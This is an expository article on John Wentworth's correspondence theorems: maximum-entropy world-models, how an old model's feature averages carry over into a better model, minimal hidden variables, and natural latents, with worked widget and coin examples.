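# Wentworth's Correspondence Theorem: Carrying Old Predictions and Values into a New World-Model

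## What a new world-model must preserve, and the tools for testing it

Wentworth's correspondence theorem is a result in probability theory about replacing one model of the world with a better one. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, published it in November 2020 as *A Correspondence Theorem in the Maximum Entropy Framework* on the discussion site LessWrong and its sister site for technical work, the Alignment Forum. It is the simpler of two theorems with which he tried that autumn to formalize the old rule from physics that a new theory must reproduce whatever its predecessor got right.

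An agent (a person, a company or a machine) has a world-model, which consists of a probability distribution over what the agent can observe and the variables used to produce that distribution. When the agent finds a world-model that predicts better, it wants to switch without losing the old model's correct predictions or the agent's goals. Goals are harder to carry over because the agent stated them in the old model's terms. For example, a factory owner who wants steady sales of green widgets may buy forecasting software that works entirely with shipping weights and card payments. The forecasts improve, but nothing in the software is labelled "green". A world-model's ontology is the set of variables and features used to describe the world. Ontology identification means finding what corresponds, in another world-model or in the world itself, to a concept in a given world-model.

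For predictions, physicists have long had the correspondence principle, which requires a new theory to reproduce the old theory's successful predictions. Newton's formula for a body's momentum is mv, its mass times its speed. The formula in special relativity is mv/√(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light. The Earth circles the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second, a ten-thousandth of c, and at that speed the two formulas differ by five parts in a billion. Close to the speed of light they differ greatly, and Newton's fails. The numbers agree at low speed even though relativity lacks one of Newton's basic concepts, a single time for the whole universe. Among slow-moving bodies, the time on any ordinary clock is a good approximation to it.

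The principle usually carries Niels Bohr's name, but he meant something narrower by it. On one reading, he meant that each permitted jump of an electron between orbits corresponds to one harmonic of its classical motion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bohr's Correspondence Principle* reports that he protested when a colleague offered him the broad version, which he thought merely "an obvious requirement for the theory". The philosopher Heinz Post gave the broad version a general form in 1971, but he reported one counterexample, which was the textbook case. He held that quantum mechanics does not reduce to classical mechanics, and he counted this against quantum mechanics. The philosopher Hans Radder has since argued that the principle does cover that case. Anyone relying on the principle therefore needs to know when it has to hold.

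### From Egan's Law to a specification

Wentworth also calls the broad principle Egan's Law, after the novelist Greg Egan's line "it all adds up to normality". On 13 September 2020, Wentworth asked on LessWrong, in a post titled "Egan's Theorem?", whether anyone knew of a proof. The theorem he wanted would say that if some data contains a pattern that chance would hardly ever produce, or that lets one compress the data a good deal, then any model of the same data either has some property that corresponds to the pattern or is wrong or incomplete, meaning that one can build a strictly better model or show that this one keeps missing the pattern.

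The specification does not assume that the future resembles the past. If the laws of physics changed tomorrow, Wentworth wrote, the old laws would still have worked until then, and a complete theory would have to account for that. He also wanted patterns that force some structure on the model, because a theorem showing only that good models predict the pattern would be close to empty. One example is a conditional independence, where two quantities carry no information about each other once one knows a third.

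One commenter doubted that any such theorem was available. The commenter granted that facts about the data stay true under a new theory. For example, if classical mechanics predicts some body of data with 75 percent accuracy, no later theory will change that figure. But the commenter thought the only guaranteed way to recover the old theory's point particles from a new theory was to use the new theory to reconstruct the data, then infer the particles from the data again. Wentworth replied that he was claiming the opposite. If one model compresses a terabyte of data to a gigabyte and another compresses it to 500 megabytes, there should be a relation between the two models that one can express without decompressing the data. If there is none, the two models must have captured different patterns, and a third model that uses both sets of patterns should compress the data further than either.

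The commenter had tried to formalize this with Turing machines, the standard idealized computers, and kept finding counterexamples. The easiest were cases where the cruder model is already so simple that knowing the better one doesn't shorten it. Wentworth thought Turing machines were the wrong setting because they hide a model's structure, but he conceded that he could not yet say what the "relation" was. To settle the dispute, they needed a class of models narrow enough to give "contains the old pattern" and "combine the two" exact meanings.

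Wentworth posted theorems for two such classes. *A Correspondence Theorem* (2020), which concerns hidden variables, appeared on 26 October, and the maximum-entropy theorem followed on 11 November. Wentworth says that he wrote down the maximum-entropy theorem first, and that its shortcomings partly inspired the other.

### Scoring a world-model

The size of a compressed file can measure how well a model predicts the data. A model that gives a data set probability p can, with a suitable code, store it in about −log₂ p bits. In the terabyte example, the two compressed files differ by half a gigabyte, or four billion bits. Ignoring the space the models themselves take up, the better model gave the data 2^4,000,000,000 times the probability that the other model did.

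Wentworth's score is the same quantity per observation. Write D for the true distribution that generates the data. The predictive power of a model M is

E[ln P(X | M) | D],

the average log-probability that M gives to data from D. Higher is better. Take a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, and count in bits, that is, with logarithms to base 2. A model on which the coin is fair scores −1 per toss. A model with the right figure scores −0.88.

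No model can beat −0.88 on this coin in the long run, and entropy explains why. The entropy of a distribution P is H(P) = −Σ P(x) ln P(x), the average surprise left for someone who already knows the distribution. It is 1 bit for a fair coin, 0.88 for this one and zero for a coin with two heads. The amount by which a model falls short of the ceiling is its Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence from the truth, KL(D‖M) = Σ D(x) ln(D(x)/M(x)), which is zero when M equals D and positive otherwise. Put together:

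predictive power of M = −H(D) − KL(D‖M).

For the model with the fair coin, the KL divergence is the missing 0.12 bits. H(D) is the same for every model, so the model with more predictive power is always closer to the truth, as measured by KL divergence. We can therefore compare an old model M1 with a new model M2 using data, without writing down D.

### Building a model from averages

The models in Wentworth's theorem come out of a recipe that the physicist E. T. Jaynes championed. Its raw material is features. A feature is a function f(X) of the observable data whose average value one uses as a fact about the data. In Jaynes's widget problem, as Wentworth retells it, a company knows from last year's records that it sells on average 40 green, 20 red and 10 blue widgets a day, and wants a probability distribution for tomorrow's sales. Countless distributions have those averages. Jaynes's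 rule is to take the one with the highest entropy, and the result is the maximum-entropy model:

P(x) = exp(λ·(f(x) − μ)) / Z, where Z = min over λ of Σₓ exp(λ·(f(x) − μ)).

Here f(x) lists the features (the three sales counts), μ lists their averages (40, 20, 10), and λ holds one number for each feature. The dot means to multiply the entries pair by pair and add the products. If X is continuous, an integral replaces the sum.

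The exponential in the formula comes from the usual method for maximizing something under constraints, which Hsu (2025) works through in detail in *Notes on maximum entropy*. The method attaches a multiplier λ to each constraint and finds the point where small changes in P no longer bring any improvement. At that point, ln P(x) must equal a constant plus λ·f(x). Minimizing the sum then sets the averages. At the minimum, the sum's slope in every λ is zero, so Σ (f(x) − μ) exp(λ·(f(x) − μ)) = 0. Dividing by Z shows that the model's average of f is μ.

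For green sales alone, if the possible counts are the whole numbers from zero up, with equal weight, the sum is lowest at λ = ln(40/41), about −0.025. The model is then a geometric distribution in which each count is 40/41 as probable as the count below it. Its standard deviation is √(40 × 41), about 40.5. The most probable count is zero, and the chance of more than 80 green sales in a day is 13.5 percent. A sales manager would rightly find this absurd, because sales managers know more about daily sales than the mean.

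We add further knowledge as further features. If the daily variance of green sales turns out to be 10, we add the feature (green − 40)² with average 10. This puts another term, with its own λ, in the exponent, and we solve for all the λ's again. The mean stays at 40 and the standard deviation drops from 40.5 to 3.2. A feature can also represent an event, using a function that equals 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not. The average of that function is the event's probability. Requiring the function for "at least 40 green orders" to average 1 rules out every lower count and keeps the relative weights of the rest, just as Bayes' rule does. *The Zen of Maxent as a Generalization of Bayes Updates*, a later LessWrong post, bases its case for the method on this agreement.

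All of this assumes the averages are known, which critics have disputed. A company has only a year of records, and setting the model's average equal to the recorded average is a further decision. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, argues that other ways of turning data into constraints lead to very different probabilities, and that Jaynes's defence of the usual way is unsatisfactory. The statistician Cosma Shalizi points out in *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006) that in some models of random networks, the distribution has two peaks and the average lies between them, at a value that almost never occurs. Such a model can match the average and still make the actual observation almost impossible. Even without this problem, a sample average rarely equals the true one, so Hsu (2025), in *Maximum entropy models*, lets the model's averages fall within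 a margin around the measured ones.

Wentworth assumes so much data that the averages are exactly right for D. This removes sampling error from the theorem but limits where it applies. If green sales really had a standard deviation of 40.5, a year of independent days would still leave an error of about two widgets in the mean.

### Why maximize entropy, and over which possibilities

Wentworth offers two justifications for the recipe. One, from statistical mechanics, is that the vast majority of distributions that fit the averages lie very close to the maximum-entropy one. Van Campenhout and Cover (1981), in *Maximum Entropy and Conditional Probability*, proved a precise, related result. It concerns long runs of independent draws from a starting distribution g, where a run is kept only if the average of a feature h equals the required value. As the runs grow longer, the distribution of any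 single draw in the kept runs approaches g(x)exp(λh(x)), rescaled to sum to one.

The other justification is about information. Entropy measures how much we expect to learn from seeing the outcome, and someone who expects to learn little claims to know a lot already. Someone who chooses the highest-entropy distribution that fits the averages therefore assumes as little as possible beyond them.

Besides the averages, the theorem of Van Campenhout and Cover needs a starting distribution g, and the argument from information needs a list of outcomes over which to spread belief. The choice of distribution or list makes a large difference in the widget problem. Wentworth describes X as the colours of each widget ordered in a day. If X is a list in order of arrival and all lists get equal weight, green and red sales rise and fall almost in step. Giving equal weight to triples of counts instead makes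 the two colours' sales independent. Hsu shows that giving a count n the weight 1/n! leads to the Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent arrivals. Those weights are the natural ones if the possibilities are the times of day at which n orders could come in. The averages are 40, 20 and 10 in every row below.

| Possibilities and their weights | Standard deviation of green sales | Chance of more than 80 green sales | Correlation of green and red |
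|---|---|---|---|
| Triples of counts, equal weight | 40.5 | 13.5% | 0 |
| Lists of colours in order of arrival, equal weight | 40.5 | 13.5% | 0.96 |
| Triples of counts, weight 1/n! for each colour | 6.3 | under 1 in 100 million | 0 |

For anyone who cares about changes of ontology, the most serious criticism of maximum entropy is that its answers depend on the choice of language. Halpern and Koller's *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* gives the example of an object about which one knows nothing. If the language has the single word "colourful", maximum entropy gives a probability of 1/2 that the object is colourful. If the language has "red", "blue" and "green" instead, and "colourful" means at least one of them, the probability is 7/8, because seven of the eight combinations of true and false make the object colourful. The probability changes even though nobody has learned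 anything about the object.

Halpern and Koller went on to prove that an inference method whose answers never depend on the representation, and which also ignores irrelevant information, can do essentially nothing beyond logical deduction. They conclude that the choice of language itself carries information. The standard repair is to write that information down as a starting distribution and, among the models with the right averages, pick the one with the smallest KL divergence from it. *The Zen of Maxent* recommends this after a similar example, in which someone who records die rolls only as "six" or "not six" assigns a probability of 1/2 to a six. The right starting distribution gives 1/6, but choosing it requires knowing that "not six" covers five faces.

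An agent that changes its ontology may well also change its list of possibilities, and maximum entropy provides no neutral way to decide which list is right. Wentworth's theorem avoids this problem by holding X and its weights fixed, so M1 and M2 are distributions over the same observations and differ only in the features whose averages constrain them.

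## Combining the old and new models: the maximum-entropy theorem

Wentworth presents the theorem through two analysts who work from the same giant database. One looks up the averages of some features f1 and builds M1, the maximum-entropy model with those averages. The other builds M2 the same way from the averages of different features f2. M2 predicts better, so their boss plans to use it and drop M1. But the things the company cares about may be easy to express with f1 and hard with f2.

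Let M' be the maximum-entropy model with both sets of features, all at their true averages. According to the theorem, one of two things must hold:

- M' has strictly more predictive power than M2, or
- M2 already gives f1 its true averages, and M' is the same distribution as M2.

Either way, the boss can have a model that gets the old averages right and predicts at least as well as M2.

### The proof

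Taking the logarithm of the maximum-entropy formula gives

ln P(x | M) = λ·(f(x) − μ) − ln Z.

Averaging over D removes the term with λ, because the average of f under D is μ. What remains is

E[ln P(X | M) | D] = −ln Z.

Averaging over M itself removes the same term, so ln Z is also the entropy of M. Carcamo, Weaver and colleagues derive this identity in terms of code length in *Minimax entropy* (2025). We can therefore score a maximum-entropy model from the averages alone, and if two such models have correct averages, the one with lower entropy predicts better.

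Z comes from a minimization, which for the two models reads

Z2 = min over λ2 of Σ exp(λ2·(f2(x) − μ2))

Z' = min over λ1 and λ2 of Σ exp(λ1·(f1(x) − μ1) + λ2·(f2(x) − μ2)).

Setting λ1 to zero turns the second sum into the first, so the search for Z' covers everything that the search for Z2 covers. Z' is therefore at most Z2, and M' predicts at least as well as M2.

Suppose Z' equals Z2. Wentworth assumes that only one choice of λ's reaches the minimum. That choice must have λ1 = 0, which makes M' and M2 the same distribution. M' has the old averages by construction, so M2 has them too. But the assumption can fail in cases where we would expect the old and new models to agree. If both analysts looked up average green sales, that feature appears in both f1 and f2. Only the sum of its two λ's matters, so many choices reach the minimum. Hsu gives the general condition that the λ's are unique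 when no weighted sum of the features is constant, except the one whose weights are all zero.

We can drop the assumption by comparing distributions instead of λ's. If two different distributions had the required averages and tied for the highest entropy, an even mixture of them would have the same averages and more entropy. So at most one distribution with those averages can have the highest entropy. M' satisfies all of M2's constraints, and if Z' = Z2 it also has M2's entropy, so it must be M2.

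This argument requires a maximum-entropy distribution to exist. One does if X has finitely many values and some distribution has the required averages. *Conditioning moments of singular measures for entropy optimization. I* (2012) gives the corresponding result for a bounded interval when the features are powers of x. On the whole real line, a maximum-entropy distribution may not exist. For example, if x, x² and x³ must average 0, 1 and 1, the entropy can get arbitrarily close to an upper limit, but no distribution reaches it.

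The size of the improvement also has a simple formula. The difference between ln P(x | M') and ln P(x | M2) is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and the features have the same averages under D as under M'. The average improvement on real data is therefore the same as it would be if M' were the truth, and that is a KL divergence:

gain = ln Z2 − ln Z' = KL(M'‖M2).

Della Pietra, Della Pietra and Lafferty (1995) proved a more general identity in *Inducing Features of Random Fields*. In the notation used here, it gives KL(D‖M2) = KL(D‖M') + KL(M'‖M2). The last term is the part of M2's divergence from the truth that the old features remove, and KL(D‖M') is the part that remains.

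The proof never uses the assumption that M2 beats M1, which only explains why the boss wants to switch. We can find out which case holds by comparing the averages that M2 gives to f1 with the true ones, without building M'.

### Two cases worked out

Suppose 80 percent of a factory's widgets are green, 90 percent ship on time, and the two properties are independent. Let A = 1 if a widget is green and B = 1 if it ships on time. The owner's old model, M1, has the average of A as its only feature, and the new software, M2, has only the average of B. Neither model has information about the other variable, so each assigns equal probability to that variable's two values.

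| Model | Green, on time | Green, late | Not green, on time | Not green, late | Bits per widget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, the truth | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 1.191 |
| M1: average of A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.722 |
| M2, case one: average of B | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1.469 |
| M', case one: both averages | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 1.191 |
| M2, case two: probabilities of the two green outcomes | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.297 |

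In case one, M2 saves a quarter of a bit per widget over M1, but it puts the share of green widgets at 50 percent. Restoring the old average saves another 0.278 bits, which equals KL(M'‖M2), the divergence between a coin with an 80 percent chance of heads and a fair one. M' equals D here only because the two variables really are independent.

In case two, the software records the share of widgets that are green and on time (0.72) and the share that are green and late (0.08). It has no separate entry for "green", but the two numbers add up to 0.8, so adding the old feature leaves M' equal to M2. The λ's are not unique, because A is the sum of two features in M2. M2 is still 0.106 bits from the truth, because it gives on-time shipping a probability of 82 percent. Adding M1's feature does not reduce this error, because M1 has no feature about shipping.

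The new model may also almost imply an old feature's average. Carcamo and colleagues consider three variables that each take the value +1 or −1, with probability proportional to exp(3x₁x₂ − 2x₂x₃ + x₁x₃). A model that matches only the true averages of x₁x₂ and x₂x₃ gives x₁x₃ an average of −0.741, compared with the true −0.734. Adding x₁x₃ as a feature would gain only about 0.003 bits. The theorem puts this under case one, although few people would rebuild a working model for such a small gain.

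### Small samples and mismatched possibilities

The theorem requires the exact averages of D. Suppose the analysts have only 100 tosses of a fair coin, and 55 came up heads. M2 has no features and gives heads a probability of 1/2. Adding the feature "heads" with an average of 0.55 raises the log-probability of the 100 recorded tosses by 0.50 nats (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). The same change lowers the expected log-probability of 100 new tosses by 0.50 nats. Samples this uneven are common, since 100 tosses of a fair coin give a number of heads at least five away from 50 more than a third of the time.

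We cannot detect this mistake by checking the models against the recorded tosses, because the proof also holds with the sample in place of D. M' always scores at least as well as M2 on the sample, and strictly better unless M2 matches the recorded average exactly. Anyone who judged by the sample would therefore add almost every feature proposed. Della Pietra and colleagues describe the extreme case, a model with one feature for each recorded example and one more for everything else. It fits the sample almost perfectly but is useless for predicting new examples.

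Testing on fresh data exposes the error. Another remedy is the margin that Hsu allows around the recorded averages. For the coin, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives a margin of 0.136 at 95 percent confidence. A probability of 1/2 is within that margin of 0.55, so M2 stays as it is. Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2007), in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization*, studied such margins while modelling where bird species live, often from a hundred sightings or fewer. For n features that range from 0 to 1 and m observations, they proved that the fitted model's loss exceeds that of the best model of the same exponential form by at most order √(ln n / m), times a factor that depends on the size of the best model's λ's. This bound grows only slowly with the number of features.

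A different failure occurs if the two analysts use different lists of possibilities or weight them differently. Suppose green sales follow a Poisson distribution with an average of 40. The new analyst weights a count n by 1/n!, constrains the average to 40 and gets exactly the true distribution, which needs 4.71 bits a day. The old analyst gives all counts equal weight. A combined model built with the old analyst's weights is the geometric distribution, which needs 6.78 bits a day, about two more than M2, even though all the averages are right. Z' and Z2 are minima of different sums, so Z' need not be the smaller. With plenty of data, a combined model that does worse than M2 is a sign of this mistake. The analysts can fix it by using the same starting distribution for all three models. The proof then works with a weighted sum in place of the plain one.

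The models must also describe the same observations. If M2 is a distribution over shipping weights alone, the colour of a widget is not a function of M2's data, and M' is undefined. The company could enlarge X by matching each widget's colour with its shipping weight. But M2 would then assign equal probability to every colour, and the theorem would usually imply that M1's features should be added. The combined model would have the right share of green widgets without identifying anything in the shipping data that corresponds to "green".

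### What a later update can undo

Wentworth warns in the post that two models can be the same distribution today and differ after the next piece of news. In another factory, half the widgets are green (A) and 90 percent ship on time (B). M2 has only the average of B, but spreading its probability evenly also gives A the correct average, 0.5. M2 therefore already implies the old feature, and M' equals M2. The two models can differ once the company learns that 48 percent of widgets are both green and on time.

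This feature is added to M2 alongside its average for B. Together they fix the probabilities of the on-time outcomes at 0.48 and 0.42. M2 splits the remaining 0.10 evenly between late green widgets and late widgets of other colours, which wrongly raises the share of green widgets to 53 percent. M' still has the average of A as an explicit constraint, so it splits the late widgets 0.02 to 0.08 and keeps the share at 50 percent. The new fact saves about ten times as many bits in M' as in M2. Applying the theorem again would detect the loss, but only if somebody had kept the old feature and its average.

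In a comment on the post, Wentworth illustrated the problem with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1. Its fourth moment, the average of x⁴, is 3, so adding that value as a constraint changes nothing. Wentworth then set the sixth moment to 2 and pointed out that only the version with the added constraint is sure to keep a fourth moment of 3. But no distribution can have all these moments, because the square of the fourth moment can't exceed the second moment times the sixth, so the sixth must be at least 9. *A Characterization of the Cumulants as Continuous Moment-Based Statistics* (2026) discusses the general condition, which is that a certain matrix of moments must be positive semidefinite (have no negative eigenvalues). The illustration works if the sixth moment is 12. The maximum-entropy distribution with mean 0, variance 1 and sixth moment 12 has a fourth moment of about 2.8,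 and adding the constraint brings it back to 3.

Giffin and Caticha (2007) argue in *Updating Probabilities with Data and Moments* that whether an agent should keep an old constraint depends on whether the constraint is still valid. They imagine a factory that makes loaded dice, on which a two comes up on average twice as often as a five. Someone who buys one die and tosses it many times should let the results override the factory average, because that average is not a fact about this particular die. An engineer who tosses dice from the whole production line should impose the old average and the new data together. Wentworth's old features are exact facts about the same D that the new data comes from, so the agent should, like the engineer, keep them as explicit constraints, even while they make no difference to its predictions.

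### Is the theorem trivial?

Wentworth concedes that the result seems "pretty trivial", because each model contains certain facts about D, and either M2 already has M1's facts or adding them improves it. He offers two replies to this objection.

One reply is that the proof explicitly constructs the better model, which is again a simple maximum-entropy model. The construction dates back at least to 1995, when Della Pietra and colleagues built models by repeatedly adding the candidate feature expected to reduce KL divergence the most, then readjusting all the λ's. They applied this to English spelling. The program first chose the feature that a character is a lower-case letter, and with about a thousand features the model produced strings like "was", "reaser", "homes" and "thing". In Wentworth's version, the candidate features come from a model that somebody is about to discard. The combined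 model is simple to write down but can be hard to compute. Carcamo and colleagues note that finding the λ's for many interacting discrete variables usually takes heavy simulation.

The other reply is that features can encode more than plain averages. Wentworth's example is the independence of two variables, written as a family of equations E[g(X₁)h(X₂)] = E[g(X₁)]·E[h(X₂)]. The proof does not cover these equations as they stand, because a product of two averages is not the average of one function. It does cover them once the averages for one of the variables are known. For example, the first factory's widgets have an average A of 0.8, so independence means that (A − 0.8)·B has an average of zero.

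This feature matters in case two of the table. M1 correctly treats colour and shipping as independent, but only because it has no feature linking them. M2 makes them dependent, with 90 percent of green widgets on time and 50 percent of the others. Since M1's only listed feature is the average of A, the theorem adds nothing. If M1's owner also lists independence as a feature, M1's distribution doesn't change, but the combined model now matches the true distribution and saves 0.106 bits. The theorem therefore protects only the old model's listed features, and a correct prediction that merely follows from them can disappear. Fully stating independence between continuous variables takes infinitely many features, and Wentworth advises more care when applying the theorem to finite data in that case.

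The theorem also applies to fewer models than it may seem. Shalizi objects in *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* that the recipe only produces distributions of the exponential form, and adds that one can get any density p by using ln p as the feature. With that feature, the theorem would cover a neural network, for example, provided that the network's average log-probability on real data equals the average it would have if the network's model were true. But the old model would then contribute only that average, and we would learn little about the concepts it used by preserving it.

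A commenter asked Wentworth whether the final model would still have M2's strange ontology. Wentworth answered that, roughly speaking, it contains M1's features, explicitly or implicitly, but that features are "an imperfect stand-in for causal structure". The maximum-entropy theorem only constrains the distribution over observations, so if two models have the same distribution, either both satisfy the constraint or neither does, whatever variables they use. In a later post, *Maxent and Abstractions Current Best Arguments*, Wentworth tried to connect features to causal structure by matching each feature to a variable and its direct causes in a causal model, but did not yet have a fully satisfying general argument for this form. Wentworth's original specification asked for a theorem that forces some structure on the model itself, which the maximum-entropy theorem doesn't do. He thought that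 *A Correspondence Theorem*, the result on hidden variables, had more substance.

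## Finding the hidden variables that every adequate model must contain

Observations often go together because of something that nobody observes directly. Two shops may sell more umbrellas on the same days because they share the same weather. A world-model can represent the weather as a latent variable, which is a variable that we infer from observations. Given the weather, sales in the two shops are conditionally independent. For observables X₁ and X₂ and a latent variable U, this means

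P(X₁, X₂ | U) = P(X₁ | U) · P(X₂ | U).

Different models can explain the link between two variables, X₁ and X₂, with different latent variables. Wentworth's theorem of October 2020 describes what these explanations have in common. It assumes that we know the joint distribution of X₁ and X₂ exactly but can't look inside the process that generates them. Wentworth looks for a minimal explanation, U*. X₁ and X₂ must be independent given U*, and we must be able to compute U* from any other variable that makes them independent in this way. If U* exists, every model that explains the link contains the information in U*, whatever names it gives its variables.

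In a sense, most distributions have no such variable. Wentworth proved that U* exists exactly when X₁ and X₂ are independent apart from a deterministic constraint, b₁(X₁) = b₂(X₂). The functions b₁ and b₂ sort the values of each observable into blocks so that X₁ and X₂ always fall in matching blocks and are independent within each block, and U* is the block they fall in.

### Why the condition is exact

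The key step in the proof is that X₁ is itself an admissible explanation, because once we know X₁, it has no variation left that could be linked to X₂. The same goes for X₂. We must therefore be able to compute U* from either variable alone. If two values x₁ and x₂ can occur together, they must give the same value of U*, and so must all values connected by a chain of possible pairs. These connected sets are the blocks. U* can carry no information about the observables beyond the block, so if U* makes X₁ and X₂ independent, they must be independent within each block.

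For the converse, suppose the observables have this form, and let U be any variable that makes them independent. Suppose some value of U left two blocks possible, with probabilities p and 1 − p. Given that value, X₁ and X₂ would be independent, so they would land in different blocks with probability 2p(1 − p). The constraint requires them to land in the same block, so U must determine the block.

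The table below shows a case that meets the condition. X₁ and X₂ each take values from 1 to 4. The blocks are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4.

| | X₂ = 1 | X₂ = 2 | X₂ = 3 | X₂ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ = 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ = 2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ = 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| X₁ = 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

One program could generate these data by choosing a block and then drawing both values from it. Another could draw X₁ and then draw X₂ from the values that X₁ allows. The second program has no variable for the block, but its X₁ still determines the block. The block holds 0.97 bits, compared with 2.97 bits for the pair of values. This partly answers the commenter who thought that recovering an old concept required reconstructing the data. Any variable that explains the link between X₁ and X₂ is enough to recover the concept.

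Now suppose two binary variables, X₁ and X₂, are each 0 or 1 equally often and agree with probability 0.8. All four combinations are possible, so there is only one block and U* would have to be a constant. But a constant can't explain the link between the variables. The link has many explanations, such as X₁, X₂, or a hidden bit that each variable copies with an 11.3 percent chance of error. However, we can't compute the same informative variable from each of them.

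*Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) relates the condition to two older measures. Gács and Körner's measure (1973) is the most information that two people can both extract with certainty, each from their own observation. Wyner's (1975) is the least information needed to explain a correlation completely. An exact minimal variable exists only if the two measures are equal. For the binary variables above, they are 0 and 0.71 bits. Even slight noise can make the measures differ. If X₂ is a perfect copy of a fair bit X₁, both measures equal one bit. If a random bit replaces the copy one percent of the time, the mutual information only falls to 0.955 bits, but the information that both people can extract with certainty falls to zero.

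### Pooling measurements

Wentworth gave two ways to extend the exact condition, which looks too strict to be useful. One is to apply the theorem to the constraint alone. The proof of the converse didn't use independence within blocks, so if b₁(X₁) always equals b₂(X₂), any complete explanation of the link must contain that shared value, even if X₁ and X₂ are also linked in other ways. Wentworth notes that equations in physics are almost always deterministic constraints.

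The other is to pool many measurements. A few gas particles reveal little about the gas's temperature, but a large group of them gives a precise estimate. Another large group gives nearly the same estimate. Similarly, two separate sets of experiments should yield the same gravitational constant. Wentworth concluded that this constant should correspond to something in any future theory, to the extent that the constraint matches the real world.

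Pooling also works in the binary example if many observations copy the same hidden bit. If each copy has an 11.3 percent chance of error, any two copies agree 80 percent of the time. If we put nine copies on each side and take a majority vote, the two votes agree 99.7 percent of the time. The 2020 theorem still does not apply, because it requires certainty. Wentworth assumed that the theorem extends to approximations "in the obvious way".

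### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) gave the approximate version five years later in *Natural Latents*. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who have learned different models of the same environment. The agents give the observables the same distribution and agree on how to divide them into X₁ and X₂, but they may use different latent variables. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses to explain the link between X₁ and X₂.

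The paper defines two conditions:

- Mediation: the observables are independent given the latent. For example, rolls of a die with an unknown bias are independent once we know the bias.
- Redundancy: each observable alone determines the latent. In a picture of a bicycle, for example, any small patch of the frame may reveal the bicycle's colour.

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. We can estimate it from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and given the temperature, the detailed states of well-separated chunks are approximately independent.

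The central theorem is that a mediator determines every redundant variable. In the exact case, the reason is the same as in the 2020 proof. Given the mediator, X₁ and X₂ are independent, but each gives the same value of the redundant variable. Two independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so the mediator determines that value.

If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, and Bob's latent is a mediator, so Bob's latent determines hers. Conversely, suppose Alice's latent is a mediator and she can compute it from any latent Bob might choose. Bob could choose X₁ or X₂, so each of them must determine her latent, which makes it natural. Natural latents are therefore the only mediators with this guarantee. Without the restriction to mediators, a constant would also qualify, because Alice can compute a constant from any latent.

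An exact natural latent exists exactly when X₁ and X₂ are independent given the value of a deterministic constraint. This is the 2020 condition, and the latent is U*. The paper's advance is that it also bounds the errors when the conditions hold only approximately. The mediation error, ε_med, is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once we know the mediator. The redundancy error, ε_red, is the largest uncertainty about the redundant variable that remains after seeing just one observable. The uncertainty that remains after seeing the mediator is then at most

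ε_med + 2ε_red.

Wentworth and Lorell test the bound on a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000 and records each batch's median, which is whichever of heads or tails was more common. The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The medians differ only if the bias is close to one half, and the redundancy error is 0.058 bits. By the bound, the bias should determine the median to within about 0.12 bits, and the actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits. With 100,000 flips per batch, the redundancy error would fall to about 0.006 bits.

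The theorem guarantees that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists, but Alice still has to find it and work out which of Bob's variables explain the link. If Bob's only mediator is the raw data in X₁, the guarantee just means she can compute her concept from the data.

### Latents that the data leave uncertain

No finite number of flips determines the coin's bias exactly, so the bias fails the redundancy condition even though the median nearly satisfies it. For such variables, Wentworth and Lorell use a weaker condition, which requires only that once we know one observable, the other gives no further information about the latent. They call a latent that satisfies both this condition and mediation a stochastic natural latent. If each observable also determines the latent, it is a deterministic natural latent.

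A comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gives the example of a room's temperature, which affects whether a mirror is foggy and whether someone has goosebumps. Suppose both change at about the same temperature. After looking at the mirror, we learn almost nothing more about the temperature by checking for goosebumps, but we still don't know the exact temperature. The corresponding deterministic latent is roughly whether the temperature is in the range where the mirror fogs.

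Pooling has limited benefit for stochastic latents. Wentworth and Lorell suggest dividing 1,000 die rolls into two runs of 500 and treating the die's bias as a natural latent between them. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) examines two equally long runs that depend on a single unknown probability. The second run doubles the sample, which halves the variance of the estimate and so provides about half a bit more information about the probability. The redundancy error therefore stays near half a bit however long the runs are. Another latent might do better, but for two Gaussian variables whose correlation approaches 1, no latent can bring both kinds of error below about a fifth of a bit. This error becomes a small fraction of the information the variables share, which grows without limit as the correlation rises.

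Wentworth and Lorell wanted to show that they could work with deterministic latents without losing generality. Stochastic latents are easier to look for in a data set, but deterministic ones give cleaner guarantees. In the exact case, one kind exists whenever the other does. In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell posted a proof that an approximate stochastic latent implies an approximate deterministic one, with errors at most nine times as large. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (Harwood and Gillen, 2026) describes how Harwood and Gillen studied the proof for about 20 hours and found that one step could increase the error without limit. Wentworth and Lorell withdrew the proof. Harwood and Gillen still thought the result was true, because in their numerical searches the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the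 best stochastic one.

They were right that the result is true. In August 2026, Lorell (2026) announced a new proof in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, after about a month of work with large language models. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It shows that some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. Commenters lowered the factor to 96, proved that it can't be below about 1.948, and extended the result to any number of observables.

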